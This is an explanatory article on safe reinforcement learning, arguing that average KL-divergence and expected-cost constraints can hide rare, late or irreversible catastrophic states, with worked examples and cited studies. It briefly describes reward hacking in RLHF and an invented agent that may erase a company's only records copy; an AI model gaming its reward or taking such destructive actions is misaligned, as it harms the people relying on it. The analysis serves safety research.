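# Why average-case divergence constraints can hide rare catastrophic states

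## Policies, state distributions and catastrophic states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, which actions earn a high reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. A reward rarely covers everything its designers care about, so they often add a limit meant to keep the system safe. Many of these limits apply to an average, such as how far the system departs on average from an earlier version that people trust, or the average harm it causes per run.

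An average weights each situation by how often it comes up. A situation that comes up once in ten million steps therefore has almost no weight, even if one wrong action there would do irreparable harm. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and how to fix it: with a stricter measure of divergence, a limit on the worst runs, a limit on the probability of failure, or a rule that holds in every situation.

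### States, actions and runs

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the system, called the agent, is in a state s_t and picks an action a_t. It receives a reward R(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent follows its policy from a starting state and produces a run (or trajectory) s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. Two runs of the same policy can differ because both the agent's choices and the environment's response may be random.

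Language models fit this scheme too. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt, the text so far and the output of any tools the model has used, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A coarser description treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action.

Some runs stop after a fixed number of steps and others have no set end. To keep the total reward of an endless run finite, researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for 37 percent of the same reward at step 0. The expected value of the discounted total is the policy's expected return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale it by 1−γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward:

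J(π, R) = (1−γ) · E[Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t)]

### The occupancy measure

A policy determines how often the agent visits each state as well as what it does there. The occupancy measure records this as a share of discounted time:

μ(s) = (1−γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s}]

The term 1{s_t = s} equals 1 when the run is in state s at step t and 0 otherwise. The sum counts visits to s, weighting a visit at step t by γ^t. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front makes the shares of all states sum to one. Multiplying μ(s) by π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, gives the share of the state-action pair, μ(s, a).

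Discounting shifts these shares towards states the agent visits early. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a machine that starts in good condition. Under the best replacement policy, the machine is in its good state 66.67 percent of the time in the long run, but the discounted share of that state is 68.97 percent. The difference is slight because the agent keeps returning to both of the machine's states. Discounting reduces a state's share far more when the agent can reach that state only after many steps.

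The occupancy measure is useful because it turns a sum over time into an average over states. Each reward along a run belongs to some state-action pair, so one can group the rewards by pair instead of by step. The expected return then becomes

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

which is the mean reward over state-action pairs, with the occupancy measure supplying the weights. The same regrouping works for anything that one adds up along a run, including costs and divergences. For runs of fixed length without discounting, the plain share of steps does the same job.

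### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, a cost c(s, a), and a threshold d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and counts this expected-cost constraint among the most popular. In a close variant, the designer defines a set of unsafe states and assigns a cost of 1 to every step the agent spends in one, so the constraint limits the expected (discounted) number of such steps. *SteinGate* (2026) uses fixed-length runs and sums the costs without discounting.

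In all of these versions, the limit d applies to a mean over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. The regrouping above shows that the expected discounted cost equals the occupancy-weighted mean of c(s, a) multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Each state therefore contributes in proportion to its cost times its share of discounted time.

### How far one policy departs from another

The other common kind of limit needs no cost function. It compares the new policy with a reference policy, which may be an earlier version of the same system or any policy that people already trust. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

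KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is the mean logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the mean taken under P. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · P(x)/Q(x) − 1

Suppose the reference policy Q takes a risky action with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.9, while the new policy P takes each with probability 0.5. The risky action is 5 times as likely under P as under Q, and the safe action is 0.556 times as likely. The KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln 0.556, or about 0.51. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 0.556 − 1, or about 1.78.

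If the reference policy instead takes the risky action with probability 0.01 and the new policy stays the same, the new policy makes that action 50 times as likely. KL rises to about 1.61, roughly three times its earlier value, and chi-squared rises to about 24.3, nearly fourteen times its earlier value. KL rises much less because the logarithm compresses large ratios. A third measure, the maximum ratio, is the largest factor by which the new policy raises any outcome's probability, with no averaging. It is 5 in the first case and 50 in the second.

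The order of the two distributions matters. In the first case, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51, but KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that language-model training mostly computes KL as a mean under the new policy, which gives a large penalty where that policy puts substantial probability on something unlikely under the reference policy. If the new policy gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference policy, both KL(P‖Q) and χ²(P‖Q) are infinite.

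So far the comparison concerns a single state. A whole policy has one such divergence per state, and an average divergence constraint limits their mean:

Σ μ(s) · KL(π(· | s)‖π_ref(· | s)) ≤ ε

Here π_ref is the reference policy and ε is the allowance. The weight μ(s) is usually how often the new policy visits state s, though some methods use the visits of the policy that collected the data. A designer can also compare the two policies' occupancy measures directly, which shows whether the policies reach different states as well as whether they act differently in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, since it makes only one choice. They can differ when an agent acts over many steps.

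### What engineers use a divergence limit for

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two purposes for constraining a policy, one of which is to keep each training update small. The agent gathers data with its current policy, and those data are a poor guide to a very different policy, so a large update can ruin performance. Trust-region methods put an explicit KL limit on each update. The widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead uses clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probabilities beyond a narrow band around 1. According to *OR Else* (2026), clipping does not by itself impose a KL limit.

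The other purpose is to keep a language model near the model it started from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. The score only approximates what people want, so if the language model is optimised hard enough, it finds bad replies that score well, which is called reward hacking. Trainers therefore maximise the score minus a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), where the reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a suitable β, this is the Lagrangian form of maximising the score under a hard limit on the KL divergence.

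When a limit applies to each update, the reference policy changes as training proceeds, so many small permitted steps can take the model far from where it started. A frozen reference policy limits the total distance instead. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty towards a reference model, but many developers of reasoning models had removed it. Their training runs were longer, their rewards (such as whether a mathematics answer is correct) were harder to exploit, and they wanted the model to explore further. Zhang keeps a KL term but measures divergence from the policy that generated the data, with no separate reference model.

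### What makes a state catastrophic

The frequency, severity and irreversibility of a bad state are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often the agent reaches the state, which depends on the policy and the environment. The occupancy measure is a discounted version of this frequency. Severity is the amount of harm. The harm is irreversible if nothing that happens later can undo it or make up for it.

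A catastrophic state is one whose harm cannot be undone or made good by later good behaviour, regardless of how often the state occurs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) bases its notion of catastrophe on irreversibility: a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The harm need not be vast. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) includes serious medical errors alongside attacks on critical infrastructure. But the state must be both harmful and irreversible. A robot may be unable to take back a parcel it has delivered, but the delivery does no harm, and a costly outage may end with the service restored and the customers repaid.

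Whether harm is reversible can depend on who can intervene. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) deals with mistakes that a robot cannot correct but a human operator can, by returning the system to its initial state. Those mistakes are burdensome to correct but not catastrophic. In the formal model of *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent that enters an irreversible state stays among irreversible states from then on. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that such traps do not exist. Wachi and colleagues observe that conventional algorithms rely on the agent being able to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy, an assumption that fails when the agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action.

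A small average error is good enough for an agent that can recover from its errors, but not for one that can cause irreparable harm. For that case, Plaut and colleagues require the total probability of catastrophe to be small. They calculate it by multiplying the chances of getting safely through each step and subtracting the product from 1. A 2 percent chance of catastrophe at each step may look tolerable as an average, but an agent that runs this risk 100 times has only about a 13 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

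People have to decide which outcomes count as catastrophic. *Trial without Error* (2017) used Atari games, where nothing real is at stake, and chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the chosen event was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the agent could avoid by changing course just beforehand. Often the agent could not avoid losing a point this way, because the decisive mistake could have come hundreds of frames earlier. Harm may therefore appear long after the last state in which the agent could have prevented it.

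### The gate example

In an invented numerical example, an agent works in runs of 1,000 steps and occasionally reaches a state, called the gate, where it has two possible actions. One action ends the run immediately and causes irreparable harm. The other is harmless, and the run continues. The agent could, for example, be software that looks after a company's records and occasionally faces a choice in which one command would erase the only copy.

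At the gate, the reference policy takes the ruinous action with probability 0.001. The new policy takes it with probability 0.99. Everywhere else the two policies act identically, and no other state offers a way to ruin. The environment alone decides how often the gate comes up:

- In version A, it comes up on average once in 10,000 steps.
- In version B, it comes up on average once in 10 million steps.

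The basic set-up has no discounting. The loss is 1 for ruin and 0 for everything else. Strictly speaking, the catastrophic state is the one that follows the ruinous action, and the gate is the last point where the agent can avoid it. Ruin is equally severe and final in both versions, which differ only in how often the agent has to make the choice.

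## The case for constraining averages

Engineers limit averages largely because they can measure them. Each run samples the states the agent visits, so with enough runs an engineer can estimate the mean divergence or mean cost. Theorems relate the mean divergence to a policy's expected cost, and with a suitable cost function, the expected cost limits the probability of catastrophe. But the average KL constraint began as a substitute for a stricter limit that applied at every state.

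### How the average replaced the maximum

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) presents TRPO, a training method meant to ensure that no update makes the policy worse. TRPO relies on the advantage function A(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, minus the expected total from following the old policy from s onward. If an action is expected to earn three points more than the old policy's average from that state, its advantage is 3.

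An exact identity relates the old policy π to the new policy π′:

J(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1−γ) · Σ μ′(s) · π′(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here J is the expected discounted total, without a factor 1−γ in front, and μ′ is the new policy's occupancy measure. Nobody knows how often the new policy will visit each state until it is run, so Schulman and colleagues replace μ′ with the old policy's occupancy measure μ, for which they already have data. The resulting estimate, L(π′), is called the surrogate and is accurate only for small changes of policy.

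To bound the error, suppose that in every state the two policies would choose the same action with probability at least 1−α. Up to the first step at which they differ, both have visited the same states, so the surrogate accounts for that first difference correctly. Errors come only from runs in which the policies differ at least twice, and the chance of that is of order α². The result is

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4γε/(1−γ)² · α²

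where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The quantity α is the total variation distance between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities) in the state where that distance is largest. The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound also holds with the maximum KL over all states in place of α². If the new policy maximises the right-hand side, it cannot be worse than the old one, because keeping the old policy would already make the right-hand side equal to J(π).

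The practical algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. First, Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit, requiring the maximum KL to be at most δ, because the penalty would make updates tiny. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient 4γε/(1−γ)² is 39,600ε, so a maximum KL of only 0.001 gives a penalty of about 40ε. Second, they limited the average KL over the states the old policy visits instead of the maximum. Limiting the maximum requires a separate constraint for every state, and a robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values, so they judged the problem impractical to solve. They called using the average a "heuristic approximation".

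Estimating the average is simple. A program runs the old policy, records the states, computes the KL divergence at each one and takes the mean. The largest value in the same sample is a poor estimate of the true maximum, because the sample may not include the state with the greatest divergence.

The experiments gave some support to the substitution. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and also tested the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole. They set δ to 0.01 throughout. They could compute the version with the maximum KL only on cart-pole. That version learned somewhat more slowly than the one with the average KL, and they concluded that the two limits had a similar effect.

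That comparison provides little evidence about rare states. The cart-pole policy had six parameters, so it could hardly change its behaviour in one state without changing it in many others, and the average and maximum divergence would tend to rise together. A large neural network can more easily change its behaviour in one state alone. The researchers also compared total reward, which a very rare failure would barely affect.

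Another argument for constraining the average is that a limit on the maximum lets a state that no run will ever reach block an update as easily as one that every run passes through. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, points out that nobody can evaluate a bound containing the maximum when the full set of states is unknown, and that it may be needlessly conservative when the set is large.

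Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same substitution for language models in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*. They train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and they treat each prompt as a state. They start from TRPO's guarantee, which contains the maximum KL over all prompts, and replace the maximum with an average over the prompts in the current batch "for tractability". They use the resulting optimization problem to decide how far an update may raise the probability of each correct reply. The average suits this purpose because a mistake during training is only a wrong answer, which later training can correct. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also keeps an average KL limit, in a method meant to enforce safety constraints.

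### A guarantee that needs only the average

In 2015 the average KL limit had no proof of its own. Achiam supplied one a year later, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended it to costs. Their method, CPO, raises the reward while keeping the expected discounted cost J_C below a limit d. Each update must satisfy two conditions: the surrogate estimate of the new policy's cost is at most d, and the average KL divergence from the previous policy is at most δ. The true cost can still exceed d, because the surrogate uses the old policy's visits. The proof bounds this excess in four steps:

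1. The exact identity above also holds for costs, with a cost advantage A_C in place of the reward advantage. The surrogate's error therefore comes only from the difference between the two occupancy measures.
2. Let ε now be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state, in absolute value. The error is at most ε/(1−γ) times the total difference between the occupancy measures, summed over states.
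3. That total difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies, where the average runs over the old policy's visits.
4. The average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2), by a standard inequality between total variation and KL divergence.

Multiplying these together gives

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1−γ)²

The third step is the important one because it shows why an average over the old policy's visits is still useful when the new policy visits other states. The new policy can reach those states only by first acting differently in a state that the old policy also visits. If it seldom does so, the two policies must spend most of their discounted time in the same states.

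A limit on average divergence gives some protection even when the update has no cost constraint. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the CPO result to such an update, which fits a neural network to a target policy. The bound on the increase in expected cost gains an extra term, ε/(1−γ), but remains finite.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1−γ)² is 0.0001, so CPO's bound allows an excess cost of about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100. The bound is therefore higher than any cost the agent could incur once ε is above about 0.07.

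A cruder argument gives a tighter bound at these settings. The shares in each occupancy measure add up to 1, so the total difference between two of them cannot exceed 2. Putting 2 into the second step limits the excess to 200ε, however far apart the policies are. CPO's bound is tighter than this only when δ is below about 0.0002. When ε is 1, CPO's bound guarantees an excess of at most 1 only if δ is no more than about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is about two million times smaller than the value used in the TRPO and CPO experiments.

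The theory also still depends on the worst state. TRPO's guarantee uses the maximum over states for both the divergence and the advantage. CPO's guarantee averages the divergence but keeps the maximum for the advantage, in ε. In the gate example, the new policy's behaviour at the gate makes ε about 0.99 in both versions, however rarely the gate comes up. An engineer who has never observed the gate has no data for estimating that value. Achiam acknowledges that ε is hard to estimate. Assuming the worst case may make the updates too cautious, while using a rule of thumb may let performance fall.

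In practice, CPO relies on more than the bound. Achiam and colleagues say the update their theory guarantees would take steps too small, so CPO solves an approximate problem and checks each proposed step against estimates from sampled runs. If the policy breaks the cost limit and the approximate problem has no solution, the next update is chosen only to reduce cost. In most of their experiments, they also added a safety margin to the cost, equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

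"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots in two kinds of task. In one, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. In the other, it gathered apples and had to avoid bombs. Under CPO, the constraint cost settled close to its limit in every task, and almost exactly at it in the simplest ones. A method that instead adjusted a penalty during training often overshot or undershot the limit. For harms that are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to repeat, these results are a better argument for CPO than its worst-case bound.

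### Why expected costs are convenient

Unlike most other measures of safety, expected cost is a simple weighted sum when expressed in terms of the occupancy measure. It is a more complicated function of the policy, because the action probabilities at successive steps multiply one another. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the occupancy measure to turn a non-convex problem into a convex one, in which any local optimum is also global.

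For a finite set of states and actions with known transition probabilities, the whole task becomes a linear program: the maximisation of a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. The program chooses a number μ(s, a) for each state-action pair so as to

maximise Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ (1−γ) · d

and, for every state s, Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1−γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′)

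with every μ(s, a) at least zero. The condition for each state keeps the numbers consistent with the environment. Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The share of time in s must equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that arrives from other states. Any solution corresponds to a real policy, which one recovers by dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of state s.

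The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) draws on it and describes the method's limits. The program needs one variable for every state-action pair, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many states and does not apply directly when there are infinitely many. It is also unclear how to use the method when the transition probabilities are unknown.

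For larger problems, the same linearity allows a Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the difference. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason expected-cost constraints are popular. Such constraints account for nearly half of the works in their list of representative algorithms.

In an invented example, a delivery robot chooses between two routes on each run. The short route earns 10 but passes close to people, at a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and has no cost. With an expected-cost limit of 0.1, the best policy takes the short route in 10 percent of runs and earns 6.4 on average. The corresponding λ is 4, the penalty that makes the two routes equally attractive. With any smaller fixed penalty, the robot would always take the short route, and with any larger one, it would never take it.

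Achiam and colleagues saw similar sensitivity when they trained a four-legged robot on the circle task with fixed penalties. With a coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very large costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to search for a coefficient, because the algorithm finds the right penalty for the chosen limit.

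Setting a separate limit for each state loses much of this convenience. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, consider a cost limit that must hold from every starting state. Each starting state then needs its own λ, and an algorithm cannot add up infinitely many terms. Some of the limits may also be impossible to meet. In their emergency-braking example, a car that can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so no policy can prevent a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Ma and colleagues regard these as difficulties to overcome, and they object to expected-cost limits because they allow individual states to be unsafe. But the same difficulties explain why most researchers limited the expectation first.

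### From expected visits to the probability of a visit

With the right cost function, a limit on the expected cost also limits the probability that disaster ever happens. Constraining an average can therefore be useful even though one disaster matters more than the average over many uneventful runs.

The right cost is the charge of 1 per step in an unsafe state, without discounting, so that a run's total cost is N, its number of unsafe steps. If the run never enters the set, N is 0. If it does enter, N is at least 1. So in every run N is at least as large as an indicator that equals 1 when the run enters the set and 0 when it does not. The mean of that indicator is the probability of entering the set, and therefore

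P(the run ever enters the unsafe set) ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues prove the same inequality by summing the probability of being in the unsafe set at each step. It holds for any policy, any number of states and any environment. If the true expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.001, a run has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever entering the unsafe set. The count has to be undiscounted, because discounting would give a late visit a weight below 1.

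The inequality can be very loose. Suppose one run in a thousand enters the unsafe set and then stays there for 50 steps. The probability of failure is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number would reject this policy, even though its probability of failure is only a tenth of that limit. The expected number is never less than the probability of failure, so the inequality is suitable for a safety guarantee, but using it may reduce reward somewhat.

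Chow and colleagues show how to remove the looseness. They add a flag to the state that records whether the run has already entered the unsafe set, and they count the cost only on the first visit. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it ever enters the set and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. This turns a chance constraint into an ordinary expected-cost constraint on a slightly larger set of states. The gate example needs no flag because ruin ends the run, so its expected loss per run is already the probability of ruin.

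The protection depends entirely on the size of the limit. A limit of 1 or more implies nothing about the probability of failure, because a policy could spend one step in the unsafe set in every run and still comply. The limits in the CPO experiments lie on both sides of this line. The last column of the table treats each limit as a limit on the undiscounted number of unsafe steps or bombs:

| Task | Steps per run | Limit on expected cost | Largest probability of any unsafe event |
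|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, point mass | 50–65 | 5 | no bound |
| Circle, four-legged robot | 500 | 10 | no bound |
| Circle, humanoid | 1,000 | 10 | no bound |
| Gathering, point mass | 15 | 0.1 | 10 percent |
| Gathering, four-legged robot | 500 | 0.2 | 20 percent |

The figures in the last column are favorable to the two gathering tasks, since CPO's limits apply to discounted cost. The limits were reasonable for these simulations because a robot that strays out of the safe area for ten steps can walk back, and hitting a bomb only adds 1 to the cost. For a catastrophic state, a designer would have to set the limit no higher than the probability of catastrophe that people will accept.

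Risk accumulates over runs as it does over steps, so a limit of d per run allows a total probability of up to N · d over N runs. At 0.1 per run, the strictest limit in the table, this bound reaches 1 after ten runs. By this calculation, keeping the total below 1 percent over a million runs would require a limit of 10⁻⁸ per run, ten million times stricter than the table's strictest.

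## How an average loses a catastrophic state

An average gives a catastrophic state little weight if the agent rarely visits it, reaches it late, or never reaches it in most runs. These effects are separate, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Rarely visited states

In the gate example, the new policy raises the probability of the ruinous action from 0.001 to 0.99. Its KL divergence from the reference policy at the gate is

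0.99 · ln(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.999) ≈ 6.78 nats

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) This is a very large divergence for a single choice, but an average constraint multiplies it by the gate's share of steps, and the other states add nothing.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's share of steps | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| KL at the gate | 6.78 | 6.78 |
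| Average KL over all steps | 0.00068 | 0.00000068 |
| Ruin per run, reference policy | 0.01 percent | 0.00001 percent |
| Ruin per run, new policy | 9.4 percent | 0.0099 percent |

The TRPO experiments limited the average KL to 0.01. In version A, the new policy's average KL is less than 7 percent of that limit, yet the policy ruins nearly one run in ten, more than 900 times as many as the reference policy. In version B, the average KL is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the limit. Over a million runs of version B, the new policy would ruin about 99, while the reference policy would probably ruin none.

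Tightening the limit is a poor solution, because excluding the change in version B would take a limit about 15,000 times stricter, which would apply to ordinary states too. Suppose the agent faces the same two-way choice at every step and the reference policy picks each option half the time. The stricter limit would let the new policy raise the probability of one option from 50 percent to only about 50.06 percent, so it could learn almost nothing.

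Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for language models, no limit on a reply's total KL divergence, or on its average per token, can bound the maximum KL across contexts (a context is the prompt plus the text so far). Suppose one context comes up with probability p and has a KL of 1, while the policies agree in every other context. The maximum KL is 1 however small p is, but the total KL for a reply is only p.

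Their remedy discards any training sequence in which the KL at some token exceeds a threshold. It is meant to stabilise training when the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and it did so in their experiments on mathematics problems. Their main guarantee holds only if the divergence is small in every context the model could reach, but the program can check only the contexts in its sample. They treat a high acceptance rate as evidence that the condition holds. In version B of the gate example, about one run in 10,000 contains the gate, so the same test would accept about 99.99 percent of runs.

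A state's weight can also be exactly zero. TRPO weights states by the old policy's visits, so nothing the new policy does at a gate that the old policy never reached affects the average. The first deviation on the way there does count, but it can add very little divergence. Schulman and colleagues measure KL(π_old‖π_new), with the mean taken under the old policy. Suppose the agent can turn onto a side path leading to the gate at every step. The old policy turns off once in a billion steps and the new policy with probability 0.009. The divergence at each step is then about −ln(0.991), or 0.009, which is within the limit of 0.01. Over 1,000 steps the new policy turns off in 99.99 percent of runs, and if it always takes the ruinous action at the gate, all of those runs end in ruin.

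When the mean is taken under the new policy, the same change gives a divergence of about 0.135 per step, well over the limit, because the average then reflects the nine-million-fold rise in the probability of turning off. The direction of the divergence therefore matters a great deal for states that the old policy avoided, but changing it does not help when the environment rarely brings up the gate, as in version B.

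### From one step to a whole run

A limit of 0.01 sounds strict partly because it applies to one step. The probability of a whole run is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each move. When one divides a run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, the environment's terms cancel:

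ln [P_new(run) / P_ref(run)] = Σ ln [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Taking the mean of both sides under the new policy gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(runs) = Σ E[KL(π(· | s_t)‖π_ref(· | s_t))]

A run's total KL is the sum of its expected per-step KLs. An average of 0.01 nats per step therefore allows 10 nats over 1,000 steps, a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in the probability of a typical run.

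Suppose the agent reaches the gate once in every run, at the last of 1,000 steps. Reversing its choice there adds 6.78 nats of divergence, which averages to 0.0068 nats per step. That is within the limit, yet the new policy would ruin 99 percent of runs. The state isn't rare by ordinary standards, since every run reaches it, but the average divides its divergence by the length of the run.

An engineer could instead limit the run's total divergence. A limit of 0.01 nats would exclude the new policy in version A, where the total is about 0.65 nats, but would still admit the one in version B, where the total is about 0.0007 nats.

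### States reached late

Discounting shrinks a late event even if it is certain. With γ = 0.99, an event at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The effect on a cost limit depends on whether the designer charges for ruin once or at every step from then on. A permanent charge of 1 per step adds up to γ^1000/(1−γ), which is 1/(1−γ) times as much as a single charge. In this table, every run ends in ruin at step 1,000:

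| Discount factor | Single charge of 1 | Charge of 1 per step for ever | Same charge starting at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 9,048 | 10,000 |

A permanent cost describes irreversible harm better, but it makes little practical difference at γ = 0.99. The strictest limit in the CPO experiments was 0.1. A policy that caused permanent ruin in every run would still satisfy that limit if the ruin came at step 688 or later. Postponing the ruin by another 69 steps would halve its discounted cost, so a discounted limit gives the agent a reason to delay harm as well as to prevent it.

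Average divergence has the same problem. If every run reaches the gate at step 1,000 and the average is weighted by discounted occupancy with γ = 0.99, the gate's weight is about 0.0000004. Reversing the policy's choice there adds only about 0.000003 to the average KL.

Researchers sometimes choose a discounted limit by converting a limit on the number of dangerous steps. Ma and colleagues do this by assuming that dangerous steps occur uniformly through the run. They allow danger in one step out of ten and divide that rate, 0.1, by 1−γ, which gives a discounted limit of 10 when γ is 0.99. This limit is far too loose if the danger comes late. In a run of 1,000 steps, the intended limit is 100 dangerous steps, but every step from step 230 onwards could be dangerous, 770 in all, and the discounted cost would still be just under 10.

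The mismatch persists in current benchmarks. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted costs, but the safety budget applies to the undiscounted total cost over runs of up to 1,000 steps.

### Disasters among many cheap runs

Even without discounting, the cost is still averaged over runs. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, one policy has a cost of 10 in every run, and another has a cost of 0 in 90 percent of runs and 100 in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 10. So does a policy with a cost of 0 in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and 100,000 in the remaining one. All three satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25. A Lagrangian method also treats them the same, because it adjusts its penalty according to the gap between the mean cost and the limit, which is the same for each.

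In the gate example, where ruin has a loss of 1, the new policy's expected loss in version A is 0.094 per run, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

This also happens with trained systems. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, running each trained policy 100 times and measuring cost as the number of steps on which the robot broke a safety rule. On one task, CPO had a mean cost of 19, below the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. The other runs must have averaged fewer than 6, which brought the mean under the limit. On a pushing task, a policy trained by another method had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, so practically all of its cost came from that tenth. These results show low-cost runs offsetting bad ones, but the bad runs were fairly common, and 100 runs would probably miss a disaster that happens once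 in 10,000.

*SteinGate* calls this balancing of rare failures against many safe runs *expectation myopia*. It is easy to overlook when a method comes with a high-probability guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, proves that with high probability every policy it selects during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. That probability refers to whether the learning procedure finds policies with an acceptable mean, not whether a particular run is safe, and the paper states that individual runs may exceed the limit.

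Offsetting is worse when costs can be negative. If costs are never negative, a mean of at most d implies that at most a fraction d/c of runs can have a cost of c or more. With a limit of 25, at most a quarter of runs can have a cost of 100. This bound no longer holds when safe behaviour has a negative cost. For example, 99 replies at −1 and one at +50 have a mean of −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Wachi and colleagues note that their theoretical results depend on costs being positive.

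This matters for language models, since a model trained to score harmfulness may give safe replies negative scores. *Safe RLHF* (2023) initially aimed to make all replies harmless, but this was hard to guarantee, so it limited the expected cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how this can fail, a problem it calls "safety compensation". Its experiment started with a language model whose mean cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied.

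### Changing or removing the discount

A higher discount factor than the one in these examples helps with late harm, but the designer has to know roughly how late the harm might come. At γ = 0.9999, ruin at step 1,000 keeps 90 percent of its weight, while ruin at step 100,000 has a weight of about 0.00005, almost exactly what ruin at step 1,000 had in those examples. A higher discount factor also weakens guarantees such as CPO's, whose bound has (1−γ)² in the denominator, and it doesn't help with a state that is rare at every step.

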